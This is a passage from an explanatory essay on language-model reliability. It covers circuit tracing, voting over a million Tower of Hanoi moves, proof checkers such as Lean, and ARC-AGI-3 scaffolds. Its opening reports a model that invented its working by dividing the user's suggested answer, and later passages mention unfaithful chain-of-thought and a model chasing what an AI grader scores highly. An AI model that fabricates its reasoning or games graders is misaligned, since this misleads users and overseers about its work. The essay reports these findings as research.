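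The method also showed the model inventing its working. One problem asked for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. The user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the trace showed that it got this figure by dividing 4 by 5. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

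### From Dallas to Austin

When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found that it both works out that Dallas is in Texas and uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin", but there is also a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

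Researchers checked that the intermediate step matters by replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the direct connection alone could not have produced that answer.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026), Patel, Zhang and Hu automated the slowest part of this work by having a language model group and label the features. For 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals, their program found a group of features for the intermediate step. So the Dallas example is probably not unusual, though finding the step doesn't show how much each answer depended on it.

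A model can have both facts a question requires but fail to combine them, which from the outside looks like a missing fact. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When it answered wrongly with dots, its activations still contained both numbers but not their sum. They also describe earlier work by Biran and colleagues, in which models sometimes retrieved the intermediate fact too late in the network to use it. Copying the late activations back to an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

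### A general rule learned late

Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each respond to some pattern in the problem and make certain answers more likely. The answer to a problem such as 36 + 59 depends on many of these partial clues, and no single neuron adds the numbers.

The small network that learned to add on a circle of 113 seems to be the opposite case, since it replaced its memorised sums with one rule. Researchers call such late improvement on new cases "grokking". Beckmann and Queloz explain that it depended on a penalty for large weights (another name for parameters). A rule that covers every sum needs fewer weights than a memorised table, so once the rule had formed, the penalty gradually removed the table.

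But the rule also combines partial clues. To find a + b, the network scores every possible answer c on several circles:

score of c = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here k is the number of times a circle wraps around between 0 and 113, and the sum runs over the circles. The cosine is 1 when c is correct. The network used five circles, but two are enough to show why it needs more than one. For 55 + 71, where the correct answer is 13, three of the candidates score as follows:

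| Candidate answer | Circle with k = 1 | Circle with k = 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 62 | −0.91 | 0.998 | 0.08 |

13 is hard to distinguish from 14 on the first circle and from 62 on the second, but the two circles together identify the number clearly. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly combines an estimate of the size, which can't distinguish 95 from 94, with the last digit, which can't distinguish 95 from 85.

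A method made of partial clues can therefore be perfectly reliable if the clues together settle every case. On the circle of 113 they do, because the same geometry applies to every pair of numbers. Heuristics that a model has learned from common sums may leave gaps, and a high average score won't show where they are.

### Rules and shortcuts in the same model

Training doesn't always remove shortcuts once a model has found a better method. Lindsey and colleagues found several different paths to the answer in almost every prompt they traced. Beckmann and Queloz base their description of a "motley mix" of mechanisms on this evidence.

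Beckmann and Queloz also cite a broader test by Merullo and colleagues, who separated the weights that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second group made the model worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but mostly preserved its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a given passage. So the general and specialised mechanisms are at least partly distinct.

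A simple calculation shows how such a mixture leads to uneven reliability. Suppose that a model's chance of answering correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r + s))

where r is the support for the right answer from a sound rule and s is the support from a shortcut. The rule always contributes 2. The shortcut adds 1 in ordinary cases but subtracts 3 in the few where it is misleading.

| | Ordinary case | Misleading case |
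|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 88% | 88% |
| Rule and shortcut | 95% | 27% |

If 2% of the test questions are misleading, the model with both the rule and the shortcut scores 94%, compared with 88% for the rule alone. Training that rewards average accuracy will therefore keep the shortcut. The rule is intact even in the cases the model usually gets wrong, as it was in the syllogisms about apples and institutions, so finding a rule inside a model doesn't show that the model will follow it.

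Beckmann and Queloz conclude that people can't trust such a system as they would trust someone who works from a few principles, because even broad success may rest on many shortcuts. They grant that people use shortcuts too, but say people are distinctively able to override them. Models could acquire more of that ability. A chain of thought already gives a reasoning model a chance to apply a rule explicitly after a shortcut has suggested an answer. But the rule can override the shortcut only if the written step affects the answer, which the decorative checks in Zhao's study did not.

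### What circuit tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from the successes. Even in these examples, the graphs show a small fraction of what the model does. The substitute network reproduces the original imperfectly, and the method doesn't explain why the model attends to one part of a prompt rather than another. In the cosine problem, the researchers could see that the model worked backwards from the user's suggestion, but not why it used the suggestion.

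Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, was Anthropic's lightweight model. The traced prompts were short, and the model answered most of them without first writing a long chain of thought. Nobody has published a comparable trace of a model working on a proof like the one for unit distances. Outside researchers can't attempt one because the strongest models' owners don't release the weights.

Researchers in 2026 have mostly extended the method and reduced the manual work. *ADAG* (2026) traces a model's own neurons and automatically describes what groups of them do. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces individual sentences of a chain of thought. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to versions of Google's Gemma 3 that can read images. It reports that tracing the answer to one simple question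 about an image takes 20 minutes on a high-end processor. At that rate, tracing every token in a 10,000-token chain of thought would take about 139 days.

Because of these limits, a trace gives better evidence that a model used a particular step than that it took no shortcut. When researchers replace "Texas" with "California" and the answer changes to Sacramento, they have good evidence that the model used the intermediate step on that question. But the model may still have a shortcut that the method can't detect, even if the trace reveals none. An airline could therefore use a trace to find out why its chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund, but a trace that looked sound would not show that the chatbot will get the next refund right.

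## How far training, checking and tools can make a model reliable

Tracing a chatbot's circuits can't assure an airline that the next refund will be right, but the airline can improve its chances in other ways. It can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, use other software to reject wrong answers, or train the model on cases where software can check the answers. The airline can use these methods without deciding whether the model understands refunds.

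### A million moves without an error

Apple's researchers found in 2025 that reasoning models could not solve the Tower of Hanoi beyond about eight disks. Later that year, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved it with 20 disks using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that is not a reasoning model. All 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1) were correct.

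The researchers asked the model for only one move per call. Each call supplied the rules, the current position, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. The model wrote down its move and the resulting position, and the software passed both to the next call.

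The software discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, for instance by omitting one of the 20 disks from a position. Such answers were a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

The software also chose every move by vote, collecting new answers until one had k more votes than any other. Let p be the chance that a single answer is right, and suppose all the wrong answers are identical. This is the worst case, because wrong answers that differ split their votes.

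Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins with w wrong votes and w + k right ones. Its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. If every right vote in it became wrong and every wrong vote right, the wrong answer would win, and the probability of that sequence is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so the overall odds in favour of the right answer are also (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. In other words,

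chance that the vote is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 0.99, a lead of three votes gives odds of 99³, or 970,299, to 1. That sounds safe, but over 1,048,575 moves the wrong answer would win about once on average, and the chance that it never wins is only 34%. A lead of four gives odds of 96 million to 1 and a 99% chance of a perfect run. Raising the vote formula to the power of 1,048,575 gives these chances of finishing without an error:

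| Lead required (k) | 10% of single answers wrong | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2 | about 0% | about 0% | 35% |
| 3 | about 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | about 0% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which was enough because their model's error rate was close to that in the last column.

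When 1% of answers are wrong, raising the required lead from three votes to four increases the average number of votes per move from about 3.1 to about 4.1. With about a third more computing, the chance of a perfect run rises from 34% to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per move. Using the small model also saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models the researchers considered. Some reasoning models would have cost more even if they never made a mistake, because each call is so much more expensive.

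The savings depend on splitting the task into small steps. Suppose the model had to write 1,000 moves in each call and got 1% of moves wrong. Only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely right, and two answers would hardly ever match, so the software would need an enormous number of calls to settle a vote.

### When the votes agree on a mistake

Voting corrects errors only if the model doesn't keep making the same one. If the right answer to a move comes up 40% of the time and a single wrong answer comes up the other 60%, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right one only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to 2%. One such move would probably ruin the whole run, even if the model's average accuracy over the other million moves were 99.9%.

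In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice and found no move that it got wrong both times. In the full run, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves if errors were independent. They were both wrong much more often than that when the researchers counted long or badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors.

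Move 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. In several attempts, the model read the first peg correctly but took disk 14 for the top disk on the third, and illegally moved disk 13 onto it. These attempts also put disk 13 in different places in the list, so the software counted them as two different answers. The correct move eventually won. The researchers could not explain why a few moves were much harder for the model than others that looked just like them.

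If an airline's chatbot misreads a refund rule in most of its attempts, a majority vote among those attempts would select the wrong answer. Rewording the question for each vote or using several different models might help, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest. But models trained on overlapping text may share the same misconception.

A sceptic can also object that people solved the puzzle and left the model only the routine work. The prompt contained the whole strategy, and people had decided to treat each move as one step. The researchers did this deliberately, to test a model's ability to carry out a plan separately from its ability to devise one. They mention that models most often suggest the same strategy when not given one, which weakens the objection for this puzzle. The objection still applies to most office work, where nobody knows in advance how many steps a task has or what counts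 as a step.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers had the model split multiplication problems into steps by itself, voting on how to split them. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that a model can find its own steps, though schoolbooks have for centuries explained how to break up multiplication problems.

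The formula takes p as given. The vote would have worked equally well whether GPT-4.1 mini followed the procedure in the prompt or relied on a collection of shortcuts, as long as the right answer stayed ahead on every move. How the model works internally could still matter in untested situations.

### Software that rejects wrong answers

The right answer has to be the most common one to win a vote, but it only has to turn up sometimes when there is a verifier, a procedure outside the model's own answer that accepts or rejects it.

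In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose planning systems in which a language model suggests a plan and outside critics check it, for instance by simulating each action to see whether it is possible. If a critic finds a fault, the software reports it to the model, which tries again. The critics must be outside the model because it can be bad at checking its own work. When GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour, and then criticise its results, it overlooked correct solutions it had already produced and went on to produce wrong ones.

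In the group's tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. Current models are far better, but even a 12% success rate can be useful with a verifier. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of producing a working plan, 20 attempts would produce at least one 92% of the time, and the verifier would identify it.

Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish soundness from completeness. A system is sound if every plan it delivers is correct, and complete if it always finds a plan when one exists. The critics that check the model's plans make the system sound, but its completeness depends on the model, because the critics can't supply a correct plan that the model never generates.

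Software that checks proofs can keep wrong ones out of a collection, but it can't supply the proofs a model fails to find. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. Some of the proofs were in a form that Lean, a proof checker, can check. Lance Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

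Few verifiers are perfect. Programmers often check code with a set of tests, and faulty code sometimes passes. Let f be the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong answer, and suppose that it always accepts a right one. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Chance that an attempt is right (p) | Verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers | Verifier accepts 0.1% | Verifier accepts none |
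|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% | 100% |

A test that occasionally accepts wrong answers does little damage on an easy problem. But when a model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, most of the answers that pass the same test are wrong, so the hardest problems need the strictest verifiers.

### What a proof checker cannot check

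Lean comes close to the last column. A Lean proof is a long series of elementary steps, and a small core program checks each of them. Readers have to trust that core program, but not the model that found the proof.

OpenAI relied on Lean in October 2026, when its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which a computer has to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every method needs about 2^(cn) steps. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's algorithm needs a number of steps that is roughly

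2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any constant c the exponent eventually falls below cn. The Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards, and other researchers posted simpler proofs.

Lean can establish that a proof proves a statement, but someone has to read the statement to see whether it means what people think it means. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien read it the day after the announcement, and his *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* confirms that the formal statement expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. He also calculated that the algorithm with the best bound tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). No computer could store a problem of that size.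 The theorem is true and important, but it doesn't help anyone solve a 3-SAT problem faster, and a proof checker can't detect when a reader wrongly assumes that it does.

Two other projects show the risk of reading only the headline. P versus NP is the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mintpath describes *p-neq-np-lean*, a collection of Lean files, as a "machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP". Arthanari (2026), in *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP*, claims the opposite. At least one of them is wrong, although Lean may have worked perfectly both times. Mintpath's proof rests on two added axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Mintpath calls them classical results, but a small mistake in writing down such a result could make a false conclusion provable. A formal statement can also be weaker than the claim in the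 paper's title.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI's published result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, is narrower than the company's announcement had implied. OpenAI says it will not claim the million-dollar Millennium Prize for the problem. The result comes with a Lean proof, and GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to turn the argument into Lean and check it.

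An airline could write a verifier for refunds, a program that checks each of its chatbot's answers against the fare rules. A programmer would first have to put the rules into code. If the policy allows claims within 90 days but the programmer types 30, the verifier will block every correct answer about a claim made on day 60 and pass the wrong ones.

### Questions without a verifier

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no verifier. No program can confirm that someone should accept a job in another city or that a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. Kambhampati and colleagues note that people easily mistake a general outline, such as a wedding plan, for a plan that would work, because nobody intends to carry it out step by step. In *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, published in Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati recommends combining models with verifiers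 for planning and programming. But the article notes that the tools need adjusting for each application and that the design is poorly suited to chatbots.

Chatbots commonly use a weaker aid called retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. An airline's chatbot can then base its answer on the current refund policy instead of on what it learned in training. The search picks passages whose numerical representations are close to that of the question, so if the rules for two kinds of ticket use nearly the same words, it may fetch the wrong rule. The chatbot can then mislead the customer even if it quotes that rule accurately.

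Even where software can't judge a whole answer, it can often check parts of it. The lawyers who cited cases that did not exist could have caught the error by looking the cases up in a legal database, though that would not have shown whether the real cases supported their argument. Partial checks are more useful against invented facts than against bad judgment, so how much they help depends on which errors a system makes.

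### Training on answers that software can mark

Verifiers can also grade a model's answers during post-training, before the model reaches users. Quanta Magazine reports that Kambhampati sees this as one reason reasoning models have improved so steadily at programming and mathematics. In his view, a model only has to absorb enough examples of what the steps look like to produce a plausible result that something else can verify, and it doesn't have to learn a general method of reasoning.

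The same verifier gives a weaker guarantee in training than it does in use. Suppose training raises the share of a model's plans that work from 12% to 95%. With the verifier still in place, users get only working plans, and the model needs about 1.05 attempts on average instead of about 8. If the company removes the verifier because the model has improved, one plan in 20 will fail, and users won't know which.

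Nobody has shown how far such training improves work that software can't grade. It might teach habits that are useful everywhere, such as testing an idea on a simple case or giving up an approach that isn't working. It might also teach skills that help only on problems with a definite answer.

The evidence so far is indirect, and most of it is discouraging. In September, Marcus (2026) called OpenAI's model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but expected it to do best in domains with verifiable answers and to have many problems with open-ended tasks. Epoch AI's tests in November fit that expectation, since models that solve research problems in mathematics still fell short on the group's own research and writing. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the next version solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out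 what the user wanted. He bases this on his own impressions and other users' reactions, which are weaker evidence than a controlled test.

These observations also don't isolate the effect of the training. A model might be worse at writing reports than at proofs and still be better at reports than it would have been without training on proofs. To find out, researchers would have to take two copies of one model, train only one further on checkable problems, and have people grade both on open-ended work without knowing which was which.

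Developers who want to reward good advice can use a language model as the grader, but such a grader accepts some bad answers. Training reinforces every answer it accepts, including those that score well without being good, so f in the formula above rises as training goes on. Mowshowitz complains that the new model seems "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is what one would expect if OpenAI had used such a grader, though he doesn't know how OpenAI trained the model.

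### One model in two test setups

Scaffolding can change a model's score by a lot, even when it doesn't check any answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in one setup and 70.3% in another, according to results from the test's organisers that Mowshowitz quotes.

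ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups in an analysis of the previous version. The standard one is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses older material when the conversation grows too long. GPT-6 Astra achieved these scores at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes before it acts:

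| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference, and the runs cost less at every setting. At maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of the game levels.

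The adapter only lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. It contains no information about the games and doesn't tell the model whether a move is good. Much of the shortfall in the lower score therefore comes from lost information, and a score of 62.7% doesn't mean the model couldn't work out the remaining games. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes this low score to the setup discarding the model's reasoning after each action.

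ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it allows a fair comparison between companies, and because a truly general AI should be able to manage with its own notes. That is reasonable for measuring what a model can do under fixed conditions, but a business that can choose its own scaffold has more use for the figure from the other setup. Either way, a claim about a model's reliability has to specify the software around the model as well as the tasks covered.

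Scaffolds can also make weaker models perform much better. In July, ARC Prize gave its first milestone award for ARC-AGI-3 to the research company Tufa Labs for a system built on a small open model. The system turns each game into a programming problem, in which the model writes and runs Python code, takes an action and looks at the result. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the year's contest with 72.56%. That is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard setup, but the contest used a different set of games, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

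Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would show reliability only under limited conditions. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are deterministic and have definite goals. In a booking, by contrast, the customer may change her mind halfway through, so the model can't count on predictable responses or a definite goal.

### Whether training can replace the scaffold

A sceptic may say that if scaffolding produces the reliability, the model still lacks it. A common reply is that a scaffold shows what the model can already do, and that developers can then train the model to do it unprompted. Chain of thought moved from users' prompts into post-training in this way. Kambhampati and colleagues, who are sceptics themselves, similarly recommend further training on plans that pass their critics.

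The scores in the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup offer some support. They rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's models have therefore become much better at playing the games without the adapter, though it still adds about 30 points. They may have learned to write better notes, or they may need fewer attempts to work out a game.

Some of what scaffolding does would be very hard to train into a model. To complete the 20-disk tower nine times out of ten without voting, a model could get only about one move in 10 million wrong. By the earlier calculation for tests without a failure, a developer would need to see about 30 million correct moves in a row to be 95% confident that the model was that accurate. With voting, a model that gets one move in a hundred wrong can complete the tower just as reliably.

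Training also can't supply live information, such as this morning's fares. A model that has learned from a million proofs accepted by Lean may nearly always write correct ones, but a mathematician who wants to be certain of the next proof will still check it in Lean. The reply is therefore right about habits such as working step by step or keeping notes, but much less convincing about guarantees.

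### Whether a model with a checker evaluates its own answers

Even if the bare network never evaluates its output, the systems built around it can, to varying degrees. The voting system compared answers with one another, but apart from the format check, it never checked a move against the rules of the puzzle, so an illegal move could receive votes. A system that includes Lean checks each proof against the rules of logic.

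In another of ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs. In one game, a maze with moving guards, the model first wrote a program to find its way, then added others to deal with combat and the guards' patrols. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. No person designed that check for it. Although the computer ran the comparison, the model was checking its own work, just as an accountant is when she uses a calculator to check a column of figures.

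Whether a check can go wrong in the same way as the answer matters more for reliability than where the check takes place. If GPT-6 Astra had the wrong rule for how the guards moved, the next turn of the game would show that its prediction was wrong. But suppose an airline's chatbot uses a 30-day limit on refund claims when the real limit is 90 days, and writes a program to check its own answers. The program will probably use the same 30-day limit and approve every wrong refusal. The airline will find out only when a customer complains or an employee compares the answers with the policy.
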